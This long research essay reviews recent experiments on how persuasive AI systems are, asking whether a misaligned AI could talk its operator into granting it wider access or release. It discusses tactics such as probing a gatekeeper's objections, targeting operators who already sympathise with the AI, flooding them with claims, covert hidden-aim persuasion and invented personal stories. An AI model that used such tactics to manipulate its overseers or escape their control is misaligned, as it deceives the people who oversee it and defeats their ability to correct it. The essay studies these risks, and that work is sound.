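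Suppose an operator has one of eight equally likely reasons for refusing a request, and the AI doesn't know which. A speech prepared in advance to answer one of them has a one-in-eight chance of addressing the right one. If the AI first asks her three yes-or-no questions, each of which rules out half of the remaining reasons, and she answers honestly, it will know her objection without needing a dossier on her. The ability to draw out hidden information, which Gausen rated highly, is therefore more useful to a persuader than a general ability to predict what people will do.

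It is also possible to predict a person's actions poorly and still have strong control over the outcome. A chess master has little idea which moves a beginner will make, but can be almost sure of winning because the master can find a good answer to any of them. People who expect a superintelligent AI to talk its way out often have something like this in mind, and don't claim to know what it would say.

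The comparison with chess fails because a chess player has to move, and a beginner's moves usually make the position worse, whereas an operator can keep refusing without weakening her position. The AI can learn from feedback that its approach isn't working, but it also needs a way to influence her. Its three questions might reveal that she refuses because company rules require a second signature, and there may be no reply that makes her disregard the rule.

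Feedback also helps the AI only to the extent that the operator's replies reveal what she thinks. A guarded operator who types "no" to every message reveals almost nothing, and a polite one may sound more sympathetic than she is. Tuxedage misread Alexei despite getting live replies from him throughout their game. In a real case, the operator may also make part of the decision where the AI can't observe it, after closing the window and asking somebody else.

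An AI may also be unable to correct a mistake the way a driver steers back after drifting a little. If a clumsy appeal alarms its operator, the AI may lose access to her, and she may warn her colleagues. Its first few attempts therefore have to be nearly right, so it still needs a good forecast of how she will respond.

Steering by feedback would therefore work best for an AI that sees the same operator every day and asks for small things. If she refuses to open one more shared folder, the AI loses very little, learns something about what she objects to, and can ask differently later. An assistant with thousands of users could also learn which kinds of request people usually grant, without understanding any of them individually. An AI that asked for complete release, from someone expecting the request, would get few attempts and could lose a lot by getting it wrong. It would have to predict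 the effect of its words, and the models that Shen and colleagues tested were poor at judging such effects even when they had the finished conversation.

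## How persuasive are AI systems compared with the best human persuaders?

A persuader doesn't have to predict how each listener will respond, just as a company can sell soap without knowing which viewers of its advertisement will buy it. GPT-4o was poor at forecasting changes of opinion, but it was one of several AI persuaders on the winning side of a contest against skilled humans that ran from October 2025 to May 2026.

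### Against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 typed conversations. The researchers registered their plans before collecting the data, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards.

In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with a persuader for about 14 minutes and rated it again. Nobody told the participants whether they were typing to a person or an AI. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The results are how many percentage points further average agreement moved among people who talked to a persuader than in the comparison group.

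The researchers gave the humans a good chance of matching the AI systems. They ran a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants to find unusually persuasive members of the public. They also recruited 56 debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters voted on which positions everyone would argue. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The best performers in each of these groups won up to £1,000.

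| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top tournament performers | 4 days' notice, 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 3 weeks' notice, about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours of research and 8 of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

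The AI systems moved people by about 13 points across the three experiments, and by about 14 in the first two. The best individual human, a coached debater, moved people by an estimated 9.9 points. A few human persuaders appeared to beat the AI in the raw scores, but fewer than luck alone would have produced.

The coaching tool let the debaters practise against the AI, see how far each of their old conversations had moved the listener, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 50% more factual claims. Their effect on listeners rose by only 1 point, which could be chance. Compared with the AI in the same experiment, they trailed by 6.0 points before the coaching and 4.1 after it.

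Limiting the AI's speed and message length did much more to close the gap. The debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds on each, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero. The limit cut the AI's throughput, meaning the amount of text and number of factual claims it delivered in a given time. Its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all human and AI groups, the average number of claims correlated closely with how persuasive the group was.

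Per word, the AI was as persuasive as some of the world's best debaters, who had been coached and had prepared for weeks. That is still impressive, but the tie gives no sign of an AI finding words that no human would think of, which is what people who worry about a much smarter AI often imagine. The AI seems to have won mostly by supplying more of what good human persuaders already supply.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found an AI advantage with a different comparison. The researchers showed some Americans a real advocate's video in favour of letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees that a state charges its residents, and had others discuss the policy with a chatbot. The video raised the share in favour by 13.5 points and the chatbots by 20.3. But the video lasted at most a minute, while a typical chat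 ran to seven turns, so the chatbots had much more time to persuade people.

The experts also had to compete in text chat, the AI's usual medium. Canvassers usually work in person, where their voice and face may help them. The chat software blocked pasting and typing while waiting for a reply, which stopped people from using AI-written messages but may also have slowed them down. And every persuader was a stranger to the listener. A colleague whom an operator has trusted for years might be more persuasive than any of these experts, and so might do a lot to counter an AI's arguments.

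### What a shift of 14 points means

Suppose a gatekeeper's willingness to release an AI is 5 out of 100. A 14-point increase would bring it to 19, and she would still refuse. To reach 50, she would have to start at 36, which is already quite sympathetic for someone whose job is to refuse.

An average shift of 14 points can include a few people who move much further, though. The average would also be 14 if one listener in six moved by 84 points and the other five didn't move. An AI that talked to a hundred gatekeepers who start at 5 would then persuade about seventeen of them, whereas it would persuade none if everyone moved by 14.

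The truth probably lies between these extremes. Some people do change their views a lot. 虎嗅网's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese article about a feature in the journal Science, mentions a woman whose score rose from 0 to 84.7 points. Hackenburg and colleagues found that, among participants who initially opposed the position they heard, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it. The figure for human persuaders was between 24% and 34%, depending on the group.

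These conversions are a better guide to persuading a gatekeeper than the average shift, because they show how many people changed sides. But someone who starts at 45 changes sides by moving 6 points, so a high conversion rate can come from small shifts. Also, many people who oppose a policy have hardly thought about it, whereas an operator who opposes releasing an AI has probably heard the reasons many times.

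Both effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Persuasion that fades this much would do little to sustain a political movement, but it could still be enough to free an AI, because an operator needs to agree only once.

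### Getting people to act

People can change a rating without changing what they decide to do, so the fourth experiment measured donations. Participants talked either to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers about Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised over £800,000. They then chose how much of a £1 bonus to donate. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. Most of the AI's advantage came from larger donations, although it also persuaded slightly more people to give something.

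In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article from the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) objects that gifts of a fraction of a pound may reveal little about real donations. This seems right, and the money was also a bonus that participants had only just received, which is easier to give away than savings. Still, the result does show that the AI's advantage isn't limited to stated opinions.

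*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether talking to an AI model made British adults more likely to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. Across two experiments with 14,779 participants in total, a conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first and 19.7 in the second.

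The versions of the AI that changed the most opinions weren't the ones that collected the most signatures. Telling the AI to concentrate on information about the issue worked well for changing opinions, but produced the smallest rise in signatures of the eight strategies in the second experiment. With only 15 versions to compare in one experiment and 8 in the other, the researchers could have missed a moderate link between changing opinions and collecting signatures. Still, the AI that is best at winning an argument may not be the best at getting someone to click "approve".

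Opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who already had. This suggests that the operator most at risk in an AI laboratory is one who already thinks the AI deserves wider access but hasn't got round to granting it. The AI would need much less skill to move her than to convert a sceptic, and she might not feel that anyone had persuaded her.

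### Persuading people of false things

An operator would have less to fear from AI persuasion if it worked only when the AI was right. Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues tested this with a quiz in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025). They recruited 1,242 Americans, made some of them persuaders and gave the others ten questions with two possible answers each. One question asked whether the Incas or a made-up civilisation had no written language. For each question, the researchers secretly told the persuader, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whether to push for the right answer or the wrong one.

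The most accurate quiz takers and the most persuasive human persuaders earned a £10 bonus, twice the basic fee. Quiz takers also knew that their partner might be an AI and might not be helpful. Claude still persuaded them more often than the paid humans did, whether it argued for right or wrong answers. When it argued for wrong answers, quiz takers scored lower and earned less.

So a general warning and a small financial incentive didn't protect people from a model that is now very old. But the quiz takers had no firm opinions, and the rules forbade them from looking anything up, whereas an operator who doubts what an AI tells her about its own security settings can usually check.

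People seem to be poor judges of whether an AI is telling them the truth when they can't check its claims. In the contest with the experts, whether listeners thought a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of that persuader's claims that were false. False claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as true ones.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI models talk to 3,996 Americans about a conspiracy theory that each of them was unsure about. The models could raise belief in the theory as well as lower it, though more of the very large changes came from arguing against it. People whom the AI misled trusted AI more afterwards than people whom it corrected. Instructing a model to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, but an AI trying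 to manipulate its operators may not follow that instruction. A later correction reversed the effect of the false arguments, so an operator has good reason to hear from somebody else before she decides whether to set an AI free.

### Why so little of this shows up outside the laboratory

If AI systems are more persuasive than the best humans, political campaigns should be getting remarkable results from them. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for such results after the American midterm elections of November 2026 and found hardly any. Campaigns had spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans did about 90% of that spending, yet polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points.

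The election result is weak evidence, because polls miss for many reasons and an advertisement made with AI is not a conversation. Tadepalli's figures on chatbots are more relevant. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters reported that 1.7% replied and that 10–20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more, which is two or three of every thousand voters. An hour is a demanding standard, at four times the length of a typical laboratory conversation, but few voters replied at all. 虎嗅网 likewise reports that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to talk politics with an AI.

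Tadepalli calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because the participants have signed up to listen and probably don't hold their views very strongly. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) similarly thinks that being persuasive is the easy part, getting someone's attention is difficult, and changing a view they already hold is harder still.

Linch gives more weight to AI's apparently small real-world effects than to the experiments, and places current AI somewhere between a typical person and a typical professional. This doesn't directly contradict the contest's results, because Linch counts many more things as persuasion, including building relationships and inventing ideologies. Linch also thinks experiments may understate what the models can do. In an OpenAI test, raters placed GPT-4o's written arguments at about the 78th percentile of human ones.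 When researchers from Zurich secretly deployed the same model on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, it reached the 98th percentile of users at changing minds, partly by inventing life stories for itself.

The two tests measured different things, so the rise from 78 to 98 may not be due to the freedom to lie. But the Reddit case fits Simon's explanation well. People post on that forum to invite arguments against their own opinions, so the AI already had their attention.

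In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it for eight weeks. After four weeks, without telling the users, they instructed the chatbot to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other users kept an ordinary chatbot, and at the end of the eight weeks some of them had a single conversation that openly argued against their view.

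Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted people's views by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.49. The covert chatbot had few chances to persuade. It brought up basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw the subject mentioned, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. When it did bring up the subject, it typically spent 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

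Lack of opportunity doesn't fully explain the small effect, because the researchers estimate that even users who heard the covert arguments moved by only about 0.09 points. Users of the persuading chatbot also rated it as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it than other users were, although they trusted it just as much. An AI that said more in order to persuade would therefore risk raising more suspicion.

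### An operator has to listen

Most of these explanations concern attention, and operators have to give an AI their attention as part of their job. A voter can delete a campaign's text message, but an engineer who runs an AI agent has to read much of what it writes, and its permissions come up whenever they get in the way of a task. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an online essay, argues that people may be unable to avoid a persuasive AI even if they try, because the AI could also influence their allies and shape most of what they read. But this assumes the AI already reaches many people, which an AI confined to a few operators would not.

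A smaller test by Velez and colleagues supports the point about attention. Before the main experiment, they paid users to discuss social media with the chatbot. For some users, they had secretly told the chatbot to present social media favourably. This hidden slant had about five times the effect of the eight weeks of covert argument about basic income, and some of the effect remained three weeks later. A chatbot with a hidden aim can evidently persuade people if the conversation is already about the subject of that aim, as an operator's conversations with an agent about its access would be.

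The laboratory results are therefore probably a better guide than the midterms to an AI that asks its operator directly for wider access and gives its reasons. The eight-week experiment is a closer match for an AI that slips hints into unrelated work. But an operator who has to listen may still not be open-minded, and Simon's second obstacle, that settled views are hard to shift, applies to her at least as much as to a voter.

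The AI's advantage in throughput may also be smaller at work. Participants had little to do except read the AI's messages, while a busy operator may skim a 300-word argument for network access or ask for a two-line version. Judging by the results for the slowed-down AI, an operator who insisted on two lines would face something more like a very good human debater, though she would still have to deal with it every day.

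### Conditions that no trial has tested

Nobody has measured the effect of months of open persuasion. Velez and colleagues tested weeks of contact, but the arguments were brief, hidden and rare. An AI that openly argued for more freedom to the same person every day might persuade her a little more each time, before the previous effect had faded. Or she might get bored, or learn its arguments well enough to answer them. Studies of single conversations can't show which is more likely, and almost all the evidence on repetition comes from users who heard a passing remark two or three times.

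The people being persuaded were also members of the public with no training in refusing. Hackenburg and colleagues used experts only as persuaders. A world-champion debater might be unusually hard to persuade because she knows how to find the weak point in an argument, or unusually easy because she enjoys good arguments. Security staff, auditors and experienced AI testers might differ from the public in other ways.

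Finally, no participant had a duty to say no. Signing a petition breaks no promise, and most people approve of giving 20 pence to a children's charity. A gatekeeper who released an AI without permission would break her employer's rules and might lose her job. Researchers can't ethically ask a real guard to open a real door, so the nearest evidence comes from people who opened one when someone else asked.

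## Does AI persuasion depend on understanding the individual?

The AI systems that beat champion debaters seem to have won by supplying more information, since they only tied with the debaters when limited to human speed and length. An AI can supply information without understanding the reader. If understanding adds little to persuasion, skill at modelling people matters less than it does in the old argument, where the AI talks its way out because it understands its operator.

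### A game that rewards understanding

In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Jared Moore and colleagues designed a game in which a persuader tries to get another player, the target, to choose one of three policy proposals. The persuader can win reliably only by working out what the target knows and wants. In one version, there are nine facts, covering how each proposal affects the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine and the target knows five. The target also has preferences, such as wanting fast development and not caring about trust.

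The researchers arranged the facts so that revealing all of them would fail to persuade the target. Suppose the persuader wants the target to choose proposal A. The target starts out preferring C, and would switch to B if it learned all the missing facts. It chooses A only if it learns two particular facts without learning two others, and which facts these are depends on what the target already knows and likes. The persuader could see the target's knowledge and values on the screen in some games, but had to ask about them in the rest.

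In the first experiment, the target was a simple program that always chose the proposal that was best for it, given the facts it had. It answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, and rhetoric had no effect on it. The persuaders were 124 people and o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. In the second experiment, with 152 participants, the targets were people who had to act on preferences the researchers assigned them. In the third, with 79 participants, the targets followed their own preferences.

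| Target | o3, states hidden | Humans, states hidden | o3, states shown | Humans, states shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program (about 200 games per figure) | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| People with assigned values (184 games) | 51% of 43 | 34% of 44 | 66% of 35 | 35% of 62 |
| People with their own values (146 games) | 43% of 23 | 37% of 57 | 94% of 18 | 54% of 48 |

A persuader who disclosed six facts at random would persuade the program about 7.5% of the time, so o3 did no better than chance when it had to find out the program's knowledge and values for itself. In those games o3 disclosed too much, asking an average of 4.7 questions and disclosing 5.3 facts, while the human persuaders asked 6.1 questions and disclosed 2.5 facts. Presenting many facts can be persuasive in a political conversation, but in this game each extra fact might push the target towards B.

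The same habit worked against people. When the targets' states were hidden, o3 asked them less than one question per game and still persuaded about half of them. Its lead over the human persuaders in those games could be chance, but when the states were shown, its lead was too large to be chance in both experiments. The percentages are rough, though. The 94% is 17 games out of 18, and Moore and colleagues discarded more than half the games in each experiment, mostly because the target hadn't begun by choosing the proposal that best fitted their values.

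Moore and colleagues also worked out how the program would have responded to the messages o3 sent to the people with assigned values. With hidden states, those messages would have won over the program in 2% of games, compared with 51% for people. People were easier to persuade partly because they volunteered what they wanted to know. They also tended to go along with the persuader when they lost nothing by it, whereas the program kept its first choice in a tie. These people almost never chose a worse proposal than the program would have chosen, and in about a fifth of games they chose a better one. Many of them had agreed to something that also suited them, which is milder persuasion than talking a guard into opening a door.

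The targets who followed their own preferences could also change their minds about what mattered. In one conversation, o3 argued that tight safety controls often hide problems, which might make someone who cares about safety want fewer controls.

So o3 could persuade people without first working out what was in their minds. But that knowledge still helped it. Its success rate with the program rose from 6% to 65% once the screen showed what the program knew and wanted. o3 could use a description of someone's mind but was bad at obtaining one itself. Moore and colleagues note that weak planning, or trouble with such an unhelpful conversation partner, could also explain its low success rate without the description. Newer models may well have overcome this problem.

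A guarded operator would resemble the program in that she answers only what the AI asks and judges requests by her own aims. Moore and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that humans are still more persuasive than models like o3 when the listener thinks carefully.

### What moves people in political conversations

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, 2025) provides the best evidence on what makes an AI persuasive on ordinary political issues, where nobody has arranged the facts so that using the wrong one ruins the case. Its three experiments had 76,977 participants, some of whom took part more than once, and tested 19 language models arguing for positions on 707 British political issues. The researchers measured persuasion the same way as in the later contest with debaters.

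Post-training, the training a model receives after learning from its main body of text, raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%. The model's instructions made a difference of up to 27%. A model moved people by 8.3 points on average when told only to be as persuasive as it could, and by 10.6 points when told to concentrate on facts and evidence.

Two of the other instructions relied on understanding the listener, and both did worse than the plain one. "Deep canvassing" had the model draw out a person's views and reflect them back before arguing. "Moral reframing" had it find out the person's values and fit its argument to them. Both techniques come from research on human persuaders, and Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues caution that they may work less well for an AI, perhaps because people find it less empathetic.

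The researchers also tested personalisation, or fitting a message to facts about the person receiving it. The simplest method gave the model the person's starting score and their written reasons for it. More elaborate methods trained models on this kind of information plus nine other facts, including age, party and trust in AI. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and no method added more than 1 point. The study had enough participants to show clearly that the gain was real but small.

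However, the 0.43 points measure only the effect of adding a file on someone to a conversation with them. Even the "unpersonalised" models read each reply before writing the next message, so they could still adapt to the person. Two of the models were 41% and 52% more persuasive in conversation than in a single 200-word message. Some of that gain may come from adapting to the listener and some from saying more. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025) found that neither conversation nor tailoring was clearly more persuasive than one generic message, so the value of adapting is uncertain too.

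The number of checkable claims predicted persuasiveness much better. Each extra claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness among all the versions tested. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues didn't vary the number of claims on its own, so length or an air of expertise may explain part of the association. The AI's later tie with the debaters doesn't resolve this doubt, because the limit reduced both length and the number of claims.

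Chen and colleagues gave four newer models the same instruction to use facts and evidence, and it made no clear difference overall to how persuasive they were. Claude and Grok became slightly more persuasive, while GPT-4.1's effect on the share of people supporting its side fell from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points. A model may use plenty of facts without being told to, so this is weak evidence against the idea that information persuades people. But it does show that telling a model to use more facts doesn't reliably make it more persuasive.

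The most persuasive versions in the Science study were also less accurate. When researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on providing information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion, since telling another model to make things up produced more false claims but no more persuasion. The AI Security Institute's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that models may run out of reliable facts as they try to supply more. An operator who receives a long list of reasons for granting a request should perhaps trust the later ones less.

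### Trials that seem to favour personal data

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known result on the other side. In the study, 900 people held ten-minute debates on subjects such as school uniforms, against either GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. GPT-4 with these facts raised the odds of participants agreeing more with their opponent by 81.2%, compared with human opponents who had no such facts.

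That comparison changes both the opponent and the information, but *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites the 81.2% as the benefit of personalisation alone. Isolating that benefit requires comparing GPT-4 with and without the facts. The odds were 48.7% higher with the facts, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher. Salvi and colleagues originally reported this difference as statistically significant, then withdrew the statement in an *Author Correction* (2026) after finding a calculation error. The trial is therefore compatible with both no benefit from personal data and a large one.

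Tailoring on a smaller scale has had mixed results. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024) found that political advertisements worked better when their style matched the reader's personality. It estimated that a typical improvement in the match would persuade about 2,500 more people per 100,000. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025), Carrella, Simchon and colleagues showed readers a pop-up warning about the targeting, but the matched advertisements were still more persuasive. In *Tailored Truths* (2025), personalised arguments persuaded people less than plain ones, but arguments that combined personalisation with statistics persuaded them most.

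Much of the disagreement arises because researchers compare tailored messages with different things. A tailored message fairly easily beats one written for a different sort of person, but it has more trouble beating a good message written for everybody. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tested both comparisons with appeals for donations. Appeals tailored to the wrong sort of person did worst in both of its studies, while correctly tailored appeals beat generic ones in only one of them. An AI that misjudges its operator might therefore do worse than one that doesn't tailor its request.

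What a study measures also matters. The personality study asked people how persuasive they found an advertisement, and someone can admire an advertisement without changing their mind. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, by Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts, found that GPT-4's tailored messages were no more persuasive than its untargeted ones. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best case for a policy may depend little on the audience, or that GPT-4 may have misjudged what particular groups believe.

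Salvi and colleagues' result may be partly due to message length, since they told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate. An AI that makes 25 claims will probably include one that suits almost any listener, but an AI limited to two sentences has to choose a claim that suits the particular listener. If so, knowledge about the individual would matter more with a busy operator who reads only the first two lines of a request than it did in the long conversations of the Science study.

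The personal facts were also crude in many of these trials. Demographic facts alone barely helped predict people's survey answers, so they are unlikely to show which argument would persuade someone. An AI that had worked with an operator for a year would have far better information about her. But she would also be used to the AI, and the effect of that familiarity is easy to mistake for the effect of being understood. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people asked a language model for relationship advice every day for five days. Some of the models remembered earlier conversations or had a profile of the user, and others started afresh each day. Whichever version people used, their sense of closeness to the AI, and of its competence and usefulness, changed mainly through repeated use.

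### What a better model of the operator could add

None of these trials used an AI that was good at predicting how a message would affect a particular person. A simple calculation gives some idea of what such an AI could gain.

Suppose an AI drafts *n* messages and sends the one it expects to work best on its operator. The true effects of these messages on her vary around their average with a standard deviation of *s* points, and the AI's predictions have a correlation of *r* with those true effects. If the effects and predictions follow a bell curve, the expected gain over a message picked at random is:

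expected gain = *r* × *s* × *E*(*n*)

*E*(*n*) is the average value of the highest of *n* random draws from a standard bell curve, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For 100 draws it is about 2.5, so the best prediction among 100 messages will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average prediction. Because the predictions are imperfect, that message's true effect will typically be only *r* times as many standard deviations above the average effect.

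With 100 messages and *s* at 3 points, a correlation of 0.2 gives a gain of about 1.5 points, and a correlation of 0.8 gives about 6. These inputs are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on them:

| How well the AI predicts (*r*) | Gain if *s* = 1 point | Gain if *s* = 3 points | Gain if *s* = 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 3.8 | 12.5 |
| 0.8 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 20.1 |
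| 1.0 (perfect) | 2.5 | 7.5 | 25.1 |

Drafting more messages helps surprisingly little. A hundredfold increase, from 100 drafts to 10,000, raises *E*(*n*) from 2.5 to 3.9, so the gain grows by only about half.

We know least about *s*, because nobody can test several messages on the same person without the earlier ones affecting how the later ones are received. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues take the small benefit of personalisation as a sign that people differ little in what persuades them. They may be right, but a small benefit shows only that *r* × *s* is small. Messages could differ a great deal in their effect on each person (a large *s*) while the models can't tell which would work best (a small *r*). We can't rule this out, because language models forecast changes of opinion poorly even from finished conversations.

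Research on targeted advertising is also inconclusive. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) concludes from earlier work that targeted messages rarely beat the single best message for the whole population. *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (2024) describes an experiment by Ben Tappin and colleagues in which targeted messages beat the single best message by up to 70%.

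The Science study tested choosing the best of *n*. At every turn, one model drafted 12 or 20 replies, and a second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, picked the one it scored as most persuasive. This added 2.3 points for openly available models and 0.6 for the leading commercial ones. If we treat a whole conversation as one choice among 12 drafts, for which *E*(*n*) is about 1.6, then *r* × *s* was about 1.4 points for the first group and 0.4 for the second. This conversion is rough because the model chose again at each turn, but it puts *r* × *s* for those systems near the lower end of the table, where *r* = 0.2 and *s* = 3 give 0.6.

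Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues suggest that the commercial models may have gained less because their drafts were too similar. If so, *s* depends on the writer as well as the reader. A more inventive AI could write more varied drafts and so have more to choose from, even if its operator were no easier to influence.

But only part of any gain would come from understanding her in particular, because some messages work better than others on almost everyone. Suppose these general differences account for half of the variance in the effects, with *s* still at 3 points. An AI that knew exactly how well each of its 100 messages worked on people in general, but nothing about this operator, would gain about 5.3 points. Perfect knowledge of her would raise that to 7.5. An AI could learn most of what it needs from other people's reactions, which is roughly what the second model in the Science study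 did.

The bell curve is an assumption, and it matters most for the boldest version of the claim. On a bell curve, messages far better than the rest are so rare that searching for them is hardly worthwhile. The undiscovered words Yudkowsky describes, which would change the mind of someone who cannot imagine changing it, would lie far outside the curve. If such words exist for a given operator, the formula greatly understates what an AI could gain by finding them. Studies of average effects would be unlikely to reveal them, because the models that wrote the messages didn't search for a sentence that works on only one person.

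### Why a far smarter AI might be different

AI systems now persuade people mainly by giving them a lot of relevant information, and knowing who the person is helps a little. An AI's poor grasp of an operator's personality is therefore little reassurance, since o3 persuaded people while asking them very little. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an experiment with 407 people, participants tended to side with an AI assistant against an expert's recommendation even when the assistant didn't tailor its advice. They were deciding about a fictional situation they knew nothing about beforehand, and an operator may know just as little when an AI explains an unfamiliar technical problem.

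Understanding people could still matter a lot, because the evidence comes from systems that predicted individual reactions badly or had little information about each person. Hackenburg and Margetts make the same point about their own negative result in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024). They expect other experiments to find advantages for personalisation, and think their finding may be a lower bound on what language models can do. In the table, an AI that raised its correlation from 0.2 to 0.8 would quadruple its gain without any change in its operator.

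A smarter AI would also have better information to use in its arguments. An AI asking for wider access to a company's systems may know more about them than its operator does, whereas a listener in a debate about the minimum wage has heard some of the facts and can look up the rest. The AI could then make a strong case, true or false, without understanding much about the operator's character.

Requests for release may also differ from political issues in how much the right message depends on the person. If operators refuse for very different reasons, *s* could be well above 3 points, and modelling them well would help far more than the political trials suggest. If an operator has no authority to agree, *s* would be close to zero, and even a perfect model of her would help very little.

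## How far beyond human skill could persuasion go?

There may be a limit to what an AI can persuade its operator to do, however well it understands her. That limit depends on how people respond to words as well as on how clever the speaker is. Writers who disagree about the limit often have very different degrees of skill in mind, and distinguishing between these degrees resolves some of their disagreements.

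### Levels of persuasive skill

In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, Linch (2026) sorts human persuaders into three tiers: the median person, the median professional doing their usual job, and the best humans at a particular kind of persuasion, such as Bill Clinton in face-to-face political conversation or the Chinese premier Zhou Enlai in diplomacy. Linch calls persuasion superhuman when it is meaningfully better than this top tier on several important dimensions. Other writers imagine two further levels, one at which an AI could overcome a firm refusal and one at which it could control people completely.

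| Level | What the persuader can do | Argument about release that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary person | Talk a friend into a favour | An AI with many operators finds the few who agree easily |
| Typical professional | Sell, raise money or negotiate for a living | An AI collects small permissions from busy staff |
| Best humans | Match Clinton in conversation or Zhou in negotiation | An AI recruits powerful allies, as some gifted humans have |
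| Superhuman | Clearly beat the best humans on several dimensions | Linch's warning that persuasion could be central to an AI takeover |
| Overpowering | Win over most people who are determined to refuse | The original claim that an AI could talk its way out of even the best box |
| Total control | Make anyone do anything | None |

Sceptics often attack the last of these levels, the overpowering one. It is hard to believe that any ten words could make a contented person harm her own family, but an AI trying to get network access doesn't need such words. Linch's definition doesn't require them either, since it excludes hypnosis and "cognitive exploits", meaning inputs that hijack a person's thinking the way a malicious file hijacks a program. Yudkowsky's original claim about the box does require something close to overpowering persuasion, because he expected the AI to succeed with whoever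 was guarding it. Evidence against that level therefore weakens his claim but not the arguments that require less skill.

Writers also disagree about how persuasive current AI is, though they agree on most of the facts. Tadepalli calls the leading systems superhuman "on paper" because they beat champion debaters and professional canvassers. Linch accepts those results but puts AI "well within the human range", because they come from single typed conversations, which are only a small part of what Linch means by persuasion. Linch estimates that even in the laboratory, the systems of mid-2026 fall between professionals and the best humans.

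Linch adds that people whose jobs depend on persuasion use AI about as much as other office workers, while software engineers, whose work AI does well, have adopted it much faster. Habit or a preference for meeting customers in person could explain some of this. But salespeople have money at stake, so their modest use of AI suggests that it isn't yet greatly improving their results. Tadepalli also found little effect outside the laboratory, so the two writers differ mainly over what "superhuman" means. That leaves the factual question of how far AI could exceed the best humans in Linch's wider sense.

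### Is there room above the best humans?

Linch thinks AI could become much more persuasive than the best humans and is reasonably likely to do so soon. The wide variation among humans gives this some support. A few people have founded religions or led whole countries into war, and most people are far less persuasive than that. It would be a strange coincidence if the most persuasive person ever born were also the most persuasive speaker possible. Human speakers also have limits that don't depend on their listeners, since they get tired and can hold only one conversation at a time.

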